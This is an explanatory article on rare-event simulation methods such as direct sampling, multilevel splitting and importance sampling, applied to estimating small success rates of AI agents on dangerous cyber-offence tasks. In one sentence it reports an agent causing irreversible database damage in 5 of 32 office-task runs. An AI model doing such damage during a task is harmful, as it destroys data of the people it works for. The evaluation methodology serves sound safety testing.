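# Rare-Event Simulation and the Estimation of Very Small AI Task Success Rates

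## Why very small success rates cannot simply be counted

Rare-event simulation is a family of methods for estimating the probability of events so unlikely that an ordinary simulation almost never produces one. Telecommunications engineers use it to estimate how often a buffer overflows, insurers to estimate the chance of ruinous losses, and developers of self-driving cars to estimate crash rates. People who test AI agents now face a version of this problem. An agent is a language model with software that lets it act repeatedly in a computer environment, for instance by running a command, reading the output and running another. Some of the test tasks are dangerous, such as breaking into a company's network, and for those even a small probability of success matters.

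Suppose an evaluator must determine whether an agent completes a task once in a thousand attempts or once in a million. The difference matters in practice because anyone who can run the agent once can usually run it again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $m$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^m$. Over a thousand attempts, this probability is 63% if the success rate is one in a thousand and 0.1% if it is one in a million.

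Evaluators of dangerous capabilities typically have only a handful of runs. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a test of Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The best earlier models had succeeded in six and seven out of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) also counts successes out of ten. Ten attempts are enough to tell a rate of 10% from one of 70% with fair confidence. They are too few to measure very small rates, because an agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 99%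 chance of failing all ten, and an agent that succeeds once in a million has a 99.999% chance.

### Direct sampling and its relative error

The obvious remedy is more runs. Run the whole task $n$ times and divide the number of successes by $n$. This is direct sampling; statisticians also call it crude or naive Monte Carlo, and AI evaluators call it end-to-end testing. Each complete run, from start to end, is a trajectory. Let $X_i$ be 1 if trajectory $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The estimate is

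$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i .$$

Each $X_i$ has mean $p$. Its variance is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$, because $X_i^2 = X_i$. Variances of independent runs add, so $\hat p$ has variance $p(1-p)/n$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. That last number means little by itself when $p$ is tiny. An error of 0.0001 is excellent if the true probability is one half and worthless if it is one in a million. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, therefore measure the error against $p$ itself, as is standard in the field. Dividing the standard deviation by $p$ gives the relative error:

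$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} .$$

For small $p$, the relative error is very nearly $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of successes. The precision of direct sampling therefore depends almost entirely on the number of successes. A relative error of 10% requires about a hundred expected successes. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1999) point out in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* that the number of runs needed for a fixed relative error grows in proportion to $1/p$.

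| Runs | Relative error, $p = 10^{-3}$ | Relative error, $p = 10^{-6}$ | Chance of no success, $p = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000% | 31,600% | 99.999% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 3,160% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2% | 100% | 37% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.3% | 10% | practically 0 |

Even the last row sets a modest standard, since its 10% error is only one standard deviation. Under the usual normal approximation, estimating a true $p$ of $10^{-6}$ to within 10% with 95% probability takes about 380 million runs. Chebyshev's inequality, which Bai and colleagues use because it requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution, guarantees that two billion runs are enough.

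That many runs are not feasible for an agent. Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, reports that the fastest run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network so far, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars. At that rate, a hundred million runs would cost five billion dollars and take some 60,000 years if run one after another. Cheaper models would lower the cost and parallel machines would shorten the time, but the number of runs needed would still grow as $1/p$.

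### Bias, variance and estimates that are usually wrong

An estimation procedure can be inaccurate because of its bias or its variance. Its bias is the average of its estimates, over imagined repetitions of the whole procedure, minus the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Direct sampling is unbiased (its bias is zero) for every $n$, even $n=1$.

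An evaluator usually has only one estimate, and an unbiased estimate can still be far from the true rate. If a thousand teams each run a one-in-a-million agent a thousand times, on average 999 of them see no success and report a rate of zero. One team sees a single success and reports one in a thousand, which is a thousand times too high. The average of all the reports is the true rate of one in a million, but no team's report is close to it.

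A small variance is not enough on its own either. A team that always reports zero without running anything has no variance, and so a relative error of zero, but its bias is as large as the true success rate. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the true value, equals the variance plus the square of the bias, so a method can reduce one while increasing the other. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) studied two methods that evaluators had proposed for rare successes. Both had lower variance than direct sampling but were biased, and in the experiments they underestimated the success rate, which is worse than overestimating it when the task is dangerous.

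### What zero successes allow one to say

When every run fails, the estimate is zero, and nobody should believe it. The runs do still rule out large values of $p$. If the true rate is $p$, then $n$ independent runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Take the largest $p$ for which this probability is still 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

where the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. This is the rule of three, and $3/n$ is an upper confidence bound at the 95% level. A 95% upper confidence bound is a number that a procedure computes from the data so that, in at least 95% of repetitions, it is no lower than the true value. The 95% describes the procedure. It isn't the probability that this particular agent's rate lies below the bound, which would also depend on what one believed before the test.

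The rule is best known in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) took it from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the absence of such events was compatible with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The approximation works well even in small samples. At $n=20$ it gives 15%, compared with an exact value of 14%, and at $n=10$ it gives 30%, compared with 26%.

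Ten failed attempts are compatible with an agent that succeeds one time in four. In another part of the Kimi K3 test, UK AISI and CAISI measured how often the model could turn a known software flaw into full control of the target program, and it failed in all 41 samples. The upper bound on the success rate is about 7%, but this applies to the average over the benchmark's 41 flaws. A single failed run on one flaw is compatible with a success rate of up to 95% on that flaw.

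The same arithmetic applies when the event is not rare. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran agents repeatedly on office-software tasks and checked the database afterwards for irreversible damage. The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage in 5 of 32 runs on one task, about 16%. At that rate, a single test run would show no damage 84% of the time, and it would take 18 runs to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%.

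Lowering the upper bound to one in a million takes three million runs without a success. An agent whose true rate is one in a million would pass that test only 5% of the time, and even an agent with a rate of one in ten million would pass only 74% of the time. A pass still gives the evaluator only an upper bound, and whether that is enough depends on what the number is for. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the Zero Energy network, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. Someone trying to anticipate that jump would have wanted to know whether the older model's rate was one in fifty or one in a billion, but a short series of failures looks the same in both cases.

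### Two remedies

Engineers and physicists work around the problem in two ways, which can both be illustrated with six fair ten-sided dice. Each trial consists of throwing the dice one after another, and it succeeds if all six show zero. The probability of success is exactly $10^{-6}$.

One way is to break the event into likelier stages. Choose events $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_k$ such that each can happen only if the one before it has happened, and let $A_k$ be the rare event itself. Then

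$$p = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_k \mid A_{k-1}).$$

For the dice, $A_j$ is the event that the first $j$ dice all show zero, and every factor is 1/10, which is easy to estimate by direct sampling. If the estimates are independent, the squares of their relative errors roughly add, so 5,400 throws of each die, or 32,400 in all, give the product with a relative error of about 10%. Estimating the product directly, by throwing the full set of dice, takes a hundred million throws to reach the same error.

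With dice, the chance of a zero on the fifth die is the same however the first four landed, but in most processes the chance of passing a later stage depends on what happened earlier. For example, a particle's chance of getting through the second half of a shield depends on its speed and direction after the first half. The factor $P(A_2 \mid A_1)$ is an average over the states in which trajectories arrive at the first stage, so estimating it requires starting from such states in the right proportions. Multilevel splitting obtains them by simulation. It copies the trajectories that reach each level, an intermediate threshold on the way to the rare event, and continues the copies independently. In the version that Glasserman and colleagues analyse, dividing the number of paths that reach the end by the largest number that could have done so gives an unbiased estimate.

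The other way is to sample from an altered process, called the proposal, that produces the event more often, and then to correct for the change. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of trajectory $x$ under the original process and $Q(x)$ its probability under the proposal. The ratio $w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)$ is the weight of the trajectory. Since $P(x) = Q(x)\,w(x)$,

$$p = E_Q\big[\mathbf 1_A(x)\,w(x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf 1_A(x_i)\,w(x_i),$$

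where the $x_i$ come from the proposal and $\mathbf 1_A(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is a success and 0 otherwise. This is importance sampling. Load the dice so that each shows zero half the time, and all six show zero once in 64 throws. Each such success has weight $(0.1/0.5)^6 = 0.000064$, and 0.000064 divided by 64 is one in a million again. About 6,300 throws now give a relative error of 10%.

The reweighted average is unbiased for any proposal that gives every possible success some chance of occurring, but its variance can be large. With the loaded dice, every success has the same weight. Weights generally differ, though, sometimes by orders of magnitude, and then a few trajectories with large weights dominate the sum. Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, note that it is not hard to find examples where a plausible-looking proposal does much worse than direct sampling.

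### From radiation shields to agents

Splitting began with radiation. Few particles cross a thick shield, so a simulation that follows them one at a time spends nearly all its effort on particles that stop inside. In a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, Kahn (1948), in *Particle histories for plane slabs*, looked for a compromise between many easily calculated particle histories and fewer, more complicated ones. He and Theodore Harris then described splitting in a short paper in the proceedings of a 1949 symposium in Los Angeles, Householder, Forsythe and Germond's *Monte Carlo method* (1951). Whenever a particle enters a more important region, they replace it with two, give each half the weight, and follow the two independently. Halving the weights keeps the total unchanged, which is why the answer stays right on average. A few years later Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Monte Carlo*, listed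 splitting and importance sampling side by side among the ways to reduce variance. (The names took time to settle. A 1970 paper calls a splitting method "importance sampling", to the regret of Glasserman and colleagues.)

AI evaluators use methods similar to those of rare-event simulation. They can divide an agent's task into milestones, which are subtasks that mark partial progress, such as finding an administrator's password on the way to controlling a network. They then test each milestone separately and multiply the success rates, as Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024. This resembles the product of conditional probabilities. Evaluators can also let a human expert help, for example by picking the most promising of several next actions that the agent offers, and then lower the result according to how much help the agent needed. This resembles sampling from a proposal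 distribution and reweighting.

Tests of AI agents can resemble rare-event simulation without sharing its guarantees about bias and variance. Someone who writes a physics simulation sets the rules by which particles move, and so can copy a particle in mid-flight or calculate the weight of a path. With an agent, each of these steps is in doubt. The tests often start from a state that a human wrote and that the agent might never have reached. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) requires the success rates measured from such states to be at least as high as those from the states the agent meets in deployment, and stresses that milestone tests do not check this. An agent may also reach the goal by a route that skips a milestone, and an expert's choices have no obvious probability to use in the weight. An evaluator therefore needs to know which guarantees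 still hold for agents, and what to record or control to restore the others.

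## Multilevel splitting on a random walk with a known answer

A random walk on the whole numbers starts at 1. At each step it goes up by one with probability 0.4 or down by one with probability 0.6, and it stops when it reaches 0 or 20. It rarely reaches 20 because it drifts downward. Simple algebra gives the exact probability of reaching 20, which makes the walk a good test of multilevel splitting.

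Let $q(x)$ be the probability of reaching 20 before 0 from position $x$. (Chemists call this function the committor.) After one step the walk is at $x+1$ or $x-1$, so $q(x) = 0.4\,q(x+1) + 0.6\,q(x-1)$. Rearranging gives

$$q(x+1)-q(x) = 1.5\,\big[q(x)-q(x-1)\big],$$

so each difference is 1.5 times the one before. Adding up the differences, with $q(0)=0$ and $q(20)=1$, gives

$$q(x)=\frac{1.5^{x}-1}{1.5^{20}-1}, \qquad p = q(1)=\frac{0.5}{1.5^{20}-1}\approx 1.50\times 10^{-4}.$$

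About one walk in 6,650 succeeds.

### The algorithm step by step

The levels are 5, 10, 15 and 20. Stage 1 runs 1,000 walks from the starting point, each until it reaches 5 or falls to 0, and saves the state of each successful walk at the moment it reaches 5. Stage 2 starts 1,000 new walks from the saved states, using most of them several times because there are only about 76, and runs each until it reaches 10 or falls to 0. Stages 3 and 4 repeat this procedure for levels 15 and 20. The estimate is the product of the four success fractions, where each is the fraction of a stage's walks that reach the next level.

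A run fails only when it returns to 0. Dropping below the level it started from does not count as failure, so a walk that starts at 10 may sink to 3, recover and still reach 15. The formula for $q$, with a different end point, gives the exact probability for each stage:

| Stage | From | To | Probability | Expected arrivals in 1,000 runs | Average steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.076 | 76 | 3.1 |
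| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.116 | 116 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 0.130 | 130 | 40.3 |
| 4 | 15 | 20 | 0.131 | 131 | 61.9 |

The product of the four probabilities is $1.50\times10^{-4}$, which matches the known answer. A simulation only approximates this value. For example, if 84, 121, 137 and 126 runs succeed in the four stages, the estimate is $0.084\times0.121\times0.137\times0.126 = 1.75\times10^{-4}$, which is 17% too high.

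A walk that moves one step at a time can reach level 5 only by landing on 5, so all the states saved there are identical. Glasserman and colleagues analyse this case separately because each stage then amounts to repeated tosses of one biased coin. In most applications the saved states differ, as they do for particles in a shield. The distribution of states in which trajectories first reach a level is called the level's entrance distribution. It is not known beforehand, so the saved states serve as a sample from it.

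### Fixed effort, fixed splitting and RESTART

The procedure above fixes the number of runs in each stage. Garvels and Kroese (1998) call this approach fixed effort in *A Comparison of RESTART Implementations*. One can either draw a saved state at random for each run or divide the runs among the saved states as evenly as possible. Dividing them evenly gives the lower variance.

Fixed splitting instead makes a set number of copies of every trajectory that reaches a level. With eight copies per arrival, 1,000 initial walks produce an average of 607 runs from level 5, 565 from level 10 and 586 from level 15. An average of 77 of the runs from level 15 reach level 20. The estimate is the number of arrivals at level 20 divided by the largest possible number, $1{,}000\times 8^3 = 512{,}000$.

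The difficulty is choosing the number of copies, which should be close to one over the stage probability so that on average one copy of each arrival reaches the next level. With 16 copies instead of eight, the expected number of arrivals at 20 rises from 77 to 616, and the work increases too. With two copies, only about one run reaches 20. The effect compounds with every further level. In one of Glasserman and colleagues' queueing experiments, about 500 seconds of computing completed 490,000 replications with five copies per arrival, but only 1,150 with eight. Rounding can also leave too few paths at the top, as it did in another of their experiments, where the ideal number was 2.33 and they used 2 at each of 40 levels. They recommend choosing at random between the two nearest whole numbers, in proportions that give the right average.

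Fixed effort avoids both explosion and gradual extinction, which is why L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006), in *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, usually prefer it when the stage probabilities are unknown. It needs more memory, because a whole stage must finish before the next can start, and the computer must store every arrival state until then. Fixed splitting can follow one family of copies to its end before starting another, so it needs only one stored state per level.

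Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano (1994) developed RESTART for telecommunications in *Restart*. The method saves work on trajectories that fall back. Whenever a path rises to a level, it splits into a fixed number of copies, one of which counts as the original. The original continues if it drops below that level, but the other copies end. On the walk, eight copies start at 5, and the seven extra ones stop if they reach 4. If the original sinks to 2 and climbs back to 5, it splits into eight again. The estimate stays correct on average because the original represents all the copies that ended. L'Ecuyer and colleagues report that neither RESTART nor ordinary splitting is always more efficient. RESTART does less work, but copies that split late share a long common history, which adds variance.

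In a more recent version, the extra copies may fall several levels before they end. Villén-Altamirano (2019) explains in *An improved variant of the rare event simulation method RESTART* that the path that continues then takes over the weight of those that stop. These weights are easy to get wrong. Budde and Hartmanns report in *Replicating Restart with Prolonged Retrials* that when they programmed this version, they at first weighted each success by the path's current level instead of the level where it last split. Their program ran normally but gave slightly low answers on some models. They warn that statistical error often hides mistakes of this size, which is a good reason to test any new implementation on a problem with a known answer, like this walk.

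### The relative error and the cost

On the walk, the four success fractions $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_4$ are independent, since every run in a stage starts from the same point whatever happened earlier. With $n$ runs per stage, $\hat p_i$ has mean $p_i$ and variance $p_i(1-p_i)/n$, so

$$E[\hat p_i^{\,2}] = p_i^2 + \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n} = p_i^2\left(1+\frac{1-p_i}{n p_i}\right).$$

For independent factors the mean of the product is the product of the means. Multiplying the four equations, subtracting $p^2$ and dividing by $p^2$ gives the relative variance, which is the square of the relative error:

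$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \prod_{i}\left(1+\frac{1-p_i}{n p_i}\right) - 1 \;\approx\; \sum_{i}\frac{1-p_i}{n p_i}.$$

The approximation drops products of two or more small terms. For $n=1{,}000$, the four terms are 0.0122, 0.0076, 0.0067 and 0.0066. They sum to 0.0331, and the square root of that sum gives a relative error of 18.2%. The exact expression gives 18.3%.

Direct sampling with the same number of runs has 50 times the variance of splitting. In 4,000 complete walks from 1, the expected number of successes is 0.6, the relative error is 129%, and the chance of no success is 55%.

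But the runs differ in length. A complete walk from 1 usually falls to 0 almost at once and takes five steps on average, while a run from 15 takes 62. The 4,000 staged runs take about 124,000 steps and the 4,000 direct runs about 20,000. With 124,000 steps, direct sampling can complete 25,000 walks, and its relative error falls to 52%. To match splitting's 18%, it would need about 200,000 walks, or a million steps, which is eight times as many steps as splitting takes.

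Splitting's advantage over direct sampling grows as the event gets rarer. Moving the target from 20 to 40 lowers the probability by a factor of more than 3,000, to $4.5\times10^{-8}$. With four more levels, splitting takes 590,000 steps, and its relative error rises only to about 25%. Direct sampling with that many steps would produce 0.005 successes on average and have a relative error of nearly 1,400%.

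For fixed splitting, Garvels and Kroese show that the sum of the four terms is exact if we replace $n$ with the expected number of runs in each stage. With eight copies per arrival, the relative error is 22% and the expected total is 74,000 steps. Scaling the simulation up to 124,000 steps would reduce the error to 17%. This is slightly better than fixed effort because fewer runs start from the upper levels, where each run takes more steps.

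Most of the steps occur in failing runs on their way down to 0. Counting a run as failed once it drops to the level below the one it started from halves the number of steps, but makes the estimate 21% too low on average, because some of the abandoned runs would have recovered. Waiting until a run has dropped two levels reduces the bias to 1.3% but saves only 17% of the steps. L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe a way to reduce the work without adding bias, called Russian roulette. When a run drops to a lower level, the simulation ends it with probability 2/3, for example, and triples its weight if it survives. In their tests on a queueing network, methods of this type improved efficiency roughly threefold.

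### Why the product is unbiased

Stage 3 restarts from the arrivals of stage 2, which came from the arrivals of stage 1, so unusually good arrivals in stage 1 benefit all the later stages. This luck adds variance but not bias, even when arrival states differ.

The proof follows one quantity through the stages. At the end of stage $k$, let $\bar q_k$ be the average of $q$ over the saved arrivals, that is, their average chance of eventually reaching the rare event. Define

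$$M_k = \hat p_1 \hat p_2\cdots \hat p_k\;\bar q_k ,$$

and set $M_k = 0$ if no run has arrived. Before the simulation starts there is only the starting point, so $M_0 = q(1) = p$. At the last level every arrival has already succeeded, so $\bar q_4 = 1$ and $M_4$ is the final estimate. It remains to show that $M$ stays the same on average from one stage to the next.

Each run in stage $k$ starts from a saved state $x$ and scores 0 if it fails or $q(y)$ if it reaches the next level in state $y$. Its expected score is $q(x)$, because a trajectory from $x$ to the rare event must first reach the next level in some state $y$ and then succeed from there. If the starting states are a fair draw from the saved arrivals, then given everything that happened before stage $k$, the average score of the stage's $n$ runs has expected value $\bar q_{k-1}$. That average equals $\hat p_k\,\bar q_k$, the fraction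 of runs that arrived times the average of $q$ among those arrivals. Multiplying $\hat p_k\,\bar q_k$ and its expected value $\bar q_{k-1}$ by the earlier fractions, which are already fixed, shows that the expected value of $M_k$ is $M_{k-1}$. Applying this to all four stages shows that the expected value of $M_4$ is $M_0 = p$, so the estimate is unbiased.

The argument does not require the runs to be independent, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means even when the terms are related. Reusing earlier arrivals therefore does not change the mean of the estimate. The proof also works for fixed splitting if each of eight copies carries an eighth of its parent's weight.

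L'Ecuyer and colleagues give a shorter proof, which assumes that each fraction has expected value $p_k$ given the earlier counts. This is true on the walk but may not be when arrival states differ, because a high count in one stage suggests that its runs started from good states, and their descendants may be better than average too. The conclusion still holds in that case, by the argument above. *Limit Theorems for the Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (Cérou, LeGland and colleagues, 2005) also states it as a theorem for fixed effort with arbitrary arrival states.

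In their theorem, a simulation that dies out counts as an estimate of zero, which matters when runs are few. With ten runs per stage on the walk, at least one stage produces no arrivals 78% of the time. Someone who discards those attempts and repeats the procedure until it gives a positive number will report, on average, 4.6 times the true probability. Cérou and colleagues also study a version that cannot die out, in which each stage continues until it has collected a fixed number $H$ of arrivals. They prove that its estimates converge to the true probability as $H$ grows. For small $H$, the fraction of runs that arrive at each stage is too high on average. With $H=1$ and a true stage probability of 0.13, it averages 0.30.

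### The conditions

Each step of the proof depends on something a simulation can get wrong. Suppose some walkers carry a heavy load, which makes upward steps less likely. Half of the walkers who reach 15 are loaded, and their chance of reaching 20 from there is 0.01, compared with 0.25 for unloaded walkers. The average chance is 0.13, about the same as on the original walk.

The copy must include the full state, meaning everything that affects what happens next. Here the state is the position and the load. If a program saves only the position and restarts every walk at 15 without a load, it measures 0.25 in the last stage and nearly doubles the final estimate. The position looks right in every saved record, so the mistake can't be seen in the output.

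After the restart, each copy must follow the original dynamics, with fresh randomness independent of its parent's selection. The copies should also be independent of one another, although this affects the variance and not the bias. If all eight copies of a walker use the same random numbers, they take the same path, and the seven extra copies add computation but no information.

Restarts must come from states the simulation actually reached, and each arrival must get the same expected number of copies unless weights correct for the difference. Restarting only from arrivals that look promising breaks this condition, and so does restarting from a typical state written by hand. If the handwritten state is a walker at 15 without a load, the estimate for the last stage is 0.25 instead of 0.13, the same error as before.

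Finally, every path to the rare event must cross every level. The original walk always meets this condition. A walk that sometimes jumps two places can skip the number 10, but it still meets the condition if level 10 means "10 or higher", because landing on 11 then counts as reaching the level. If the level means standing exactly on 10, the simulation misses every success that jumps over it, and the product estimates only the probability of succeeding through all the levels, which is lower than the total probability of success.

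Placing the levels badly does not violate any of these conditions. It makes the estimate noisier and leaves its average unchanged.

### When arrival states differ

The variance formula requires a stronger assumption than unbiasedness does. It treats all runs in a stage as tosses of the same coin, which is correct only if the chance of success is the same from every arrival state. Otherwise, runs copied from the same arrival state tend to succeed or fail together, so a thousand runs provide less information than a thousand independent tosses.

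Garvels and Kroese calculate the effect for a second stage that starts from $R$ independent arrivals, with $c$ copies of each. Let $p_2(S)$ be the chance of success from a random arrival state $S$. Its average is $p_2$, and its variance across arrivals is $V$. Given the state, the number of successful copies has mean $c\,p_2(S)$ and variance $c\,p_2(S)(1-p_2(S))$. The total variance of that number is the average of the second quantity plus the variance of the first, which comes to $c\,p_2(1-p_2) + c(c-1)V$. Adding up the $R$ arrivals and dividing by the square of the number of runs gives

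$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_2) = \frac{1}{cR}\Big[\,p_2(1-p_2) + (c-1)V\,\Big].$$

The first term is the coin-tossing variance from before. The second is zero if all arrivals are equally good, or if there is only one copy of each.

With the loaded walkers, $V = 0.12^2 = 0.0144$. If 125 walkers arrive at 15 and each is copied eight times, there are 1,000 runs in all. The coin-tossing formula gives a relative error of 8.2% for this stage, but the true figure is 11.3%, or 11.6% if the runs are assigned at random instead of evenly. With 800 copies of each arrival, or 100,000 runs, the formula gives 0.8%, but the true error falls only to 8.3%. All the copies come from the same 125 walkers, so if 70 of those happen to be unloaded instead of the expected 62 or 63, the imbalance can be corrected only by more arrivals from the stage below, not by more copies.

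With several stages, what counts is how far the arrivals differ in their chance of getting all the way to the rare event. An arrival can be well placed for the next level and badly placed for the one after. Cérou and colleagues derive the variance for large $n$, with restarts drawn at random. In the notation used here their result is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\left[\frac{1-p_k}{p_k} + \frac{v_k}{p_k}\right], \qquad v_k = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(q(S_k)\big)}{\big(E\,q(S_k)\big)^2},$$

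where $S_k$ is a random arrival state at level $k$. On the original walk every $v_k$ is zero and the earlier formula returns. With loads, $v_3$ is 0.85, and level 15 alone adds 0.0066 to the relative variance, about as much as a whole stage of coin tossing. The remedy is to define the levels so that all arrivals have nearly the same prospects. Garvels, van Ommeren and Kroese, in *On the importance function in splitting simulation*, make this their rule, and note that it also makes the stages independent again.

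If arrivals differ enough, splitting can be worse than no splitting. But for a version that sets its levels during the simulation, *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) shows that the variance with a large number $N$ of trajectories is at most twice that of $N$ direct runs.

In practice $v_k$ is unknown, so the error has to be estimated from the spread of independent results. With fixed splitting, Glasserman and colleagues treat all the descendants of one initial trajectory as a single observation, so a thousand initial walks give a thousand independent observations, however many copies each one produced. With fixed effort, the descendants of different initial walks share a fixed number of restarts, so they are not independent. A simple solution is to repeat the whole procedure several times and measure the spread of the final estimates.

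## Choosing a progress score and placing the levels

On the random walk, position was the obvious measure of progress. Most processes have many variables, so whoever runs the simulation must first reduce them to a single progress score whose thresholds define the levels. The splitting literature calls this score the importance function. For a molecule, it might be the distance between two atoms, and for an agent, the number of milestones completed.

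### The committor is the ideal score

The best possible score is the committor $q(x)$, the probability of reaching the rare event from state $x$. If a level consists of all states with $q = 0.01$, every trajectory that arrives there has the same probability of reaching the rare event, so the terms $v_k$ in the variance formula vanish and each stage is again simple coin tossing. Any increasing function of $q$ works equally well because it ranks the states in the same order. The logarithm is convenient because levels at equal steps of $\ln q$ have equal stage probabilities.

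Position was an ideal score on the original walk because $q$ rises with position. It no longer is once some walkers carry a load.

The ideal score, the committor, includes the answer to the original problem, because its value at the starting state is the probability $p$ that the simulation is meant to estimate. Garvels and colleagues conclude that finding the ideal score is as hard as the original problem. It is usually harder, because a score needs a value for every state and $p$ is the value for only one. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* notes that finding the ideal score for a continuous process typically means solving a partial differential equation. Chemists who approximate the committor with a formula run into a related circularity. Petersen, Lichtinger and Covino (2026) point out in *Committors and Reaction Rates from Trial Functions That Violate the Boundary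 Conditions* that a smooth function that interpolates between the two end states of a reaction must also select a route between them, which is what the chemist wants to find.

For a language model, the committor satisfies the same kind of equation as on the walk, except that $q(x)$ is an average over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, rather than over two possible next positions. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this involves about $10^{47}$ possible texts of only ten tokens.

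In practice, people use approximations, and a rough one is sometimes good enough. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014) compares scores for a particle crossing from one valley of an energy landscape to another. With the committor, the variance of the estimate always stayed close to the ideal value. A simple distance score did as well in one landscape, but in another the variance increased as the crossing became rarer.

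### Two queues that must both overflow

Two queues in series show how a plausible score can go wrong. Customers arrive at the first queue at an average rate of one per minute, join the second queue after being served, and leave after being served again. The first server can handle three customers per minute and the second can handle two. The rare event is that both queues hold at least $n$ customers at once before the system next empties. Dean and Dupuis give the true probabilities: $9.64\times10^{-8}$ for $n=10$, $1.60\times10^{-15}$ for $n=20$ and $2.64\times10^{-23}$ for $n=30$.

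Total queue length is a poor score here, even though the event requires at least $2n$ customers in the system. In the long run, the probability of finding $i$ customers in the first queue and $j$ in the second is proportional to $(1/3)^i(1/2)^j$. For $n=10$, having all 20 customers in the slower second queue is therefore $1.5^{10}\approx 58$ times as likely as having ten in each. Most trajectories that reach a total of 20 have nearly all their customers in the second queue, so splitting mostly copies these trajectories, few of which go on to fill the first queue.

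With fixed splitting, suppose each path splits in two whenever the total reaches a new maximum, up to $2n$. Making two copies keeps the number of paths roughly steady, because each further customer halves the probability. For $n=30$, a path that reaches 60 customers has split 60 times and carries a weight of $2^{-60} = 8.7\times10^{-19}$, about 33,000 times the true probability. Successes therefore have to be very rare for the average to be correct. In 20,000 runs the expected number of successes is 0.6, and the estimate is either zero or at least 64% too high.

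More copies would produce more successes but also more work. With $\sqrt 6\approx 2.45$ copies per customer on average, the weight of a success falls to $6^{-30}$, below the true probability. But the number of paths now grows by 22% with every customer, and at a total of 60 it is 190,000 times as large as with two copies. The poor score makes either the variance or the work grow by a factor of 1.5 for every unit of $n$. Versions of splitting that hold the number of copies fixed, such as the one in *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting in the Small Noise Asymptotics* (2022), avoid this growth in paths, but they still concentrate their copies in whichever states score highest.

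Dean and Dupuis prove when the work stays under control. Roughly, on the way from any state to any other, a path must not split into more copies than one over the probability of making that passage. If, in addition, the copies made between the start and the rare event multiply to about $1/p$, the variance is as good as it can be on an exponential scale. For the two queues, they show that a weighted sum meets both requirements:

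$$h(x_1,x_2) = x_1\ln 3 + x_2 \ln 2 .$$

A customer in the fast first queue counts for 1.6 times as much as one in the slow second queue, because long queues are rarer at a fast server. With this score, 26 customers in the second queue alone rank as high as ten in each queue. With 20,000 runs at $n=30$, Dean and Dupuis obtained an estimate of $2.66\times10^{-23}$, with a standard error of 2.3%. Scaling the score down by 5%, so that paths split slightly less often, gave about 2.3 times the error in less than a sixth of the time, which is slightly more efficient.

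Total length is a good score for two other versions of the problem. In one, the two servers are equally fast, so the weights are equal and the weighted sum is just the total. In the other, the rare event is the total reaching a limit, as when both queues share one buffer. Dean and Dupuis estimated a probability of $3.80\times10^{-31}$ for that event, to within a few percent.

They also examine the length of the shorter queue as a score. It performs very badly, although it looks even better than the total because with these service rates the two queues usually fill up together on the way to the event. Suppose a trajectory reaches a state with 40 customers in the first queue and none in the second. The first server passes on three customers a minute and the second serves two, so after ten minutes there are typically about 20 in the first queue and ten in the second. The event for $n=10$ has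 then happened without anything else unlikely occurring. But the score was zero at the start of those ten minutes, the same as for an empty system, so with six copies per level the trajectory splits into $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, copies on the way. Such trajectories almost never occur, but one of them would contribute more to the average than all the others together.

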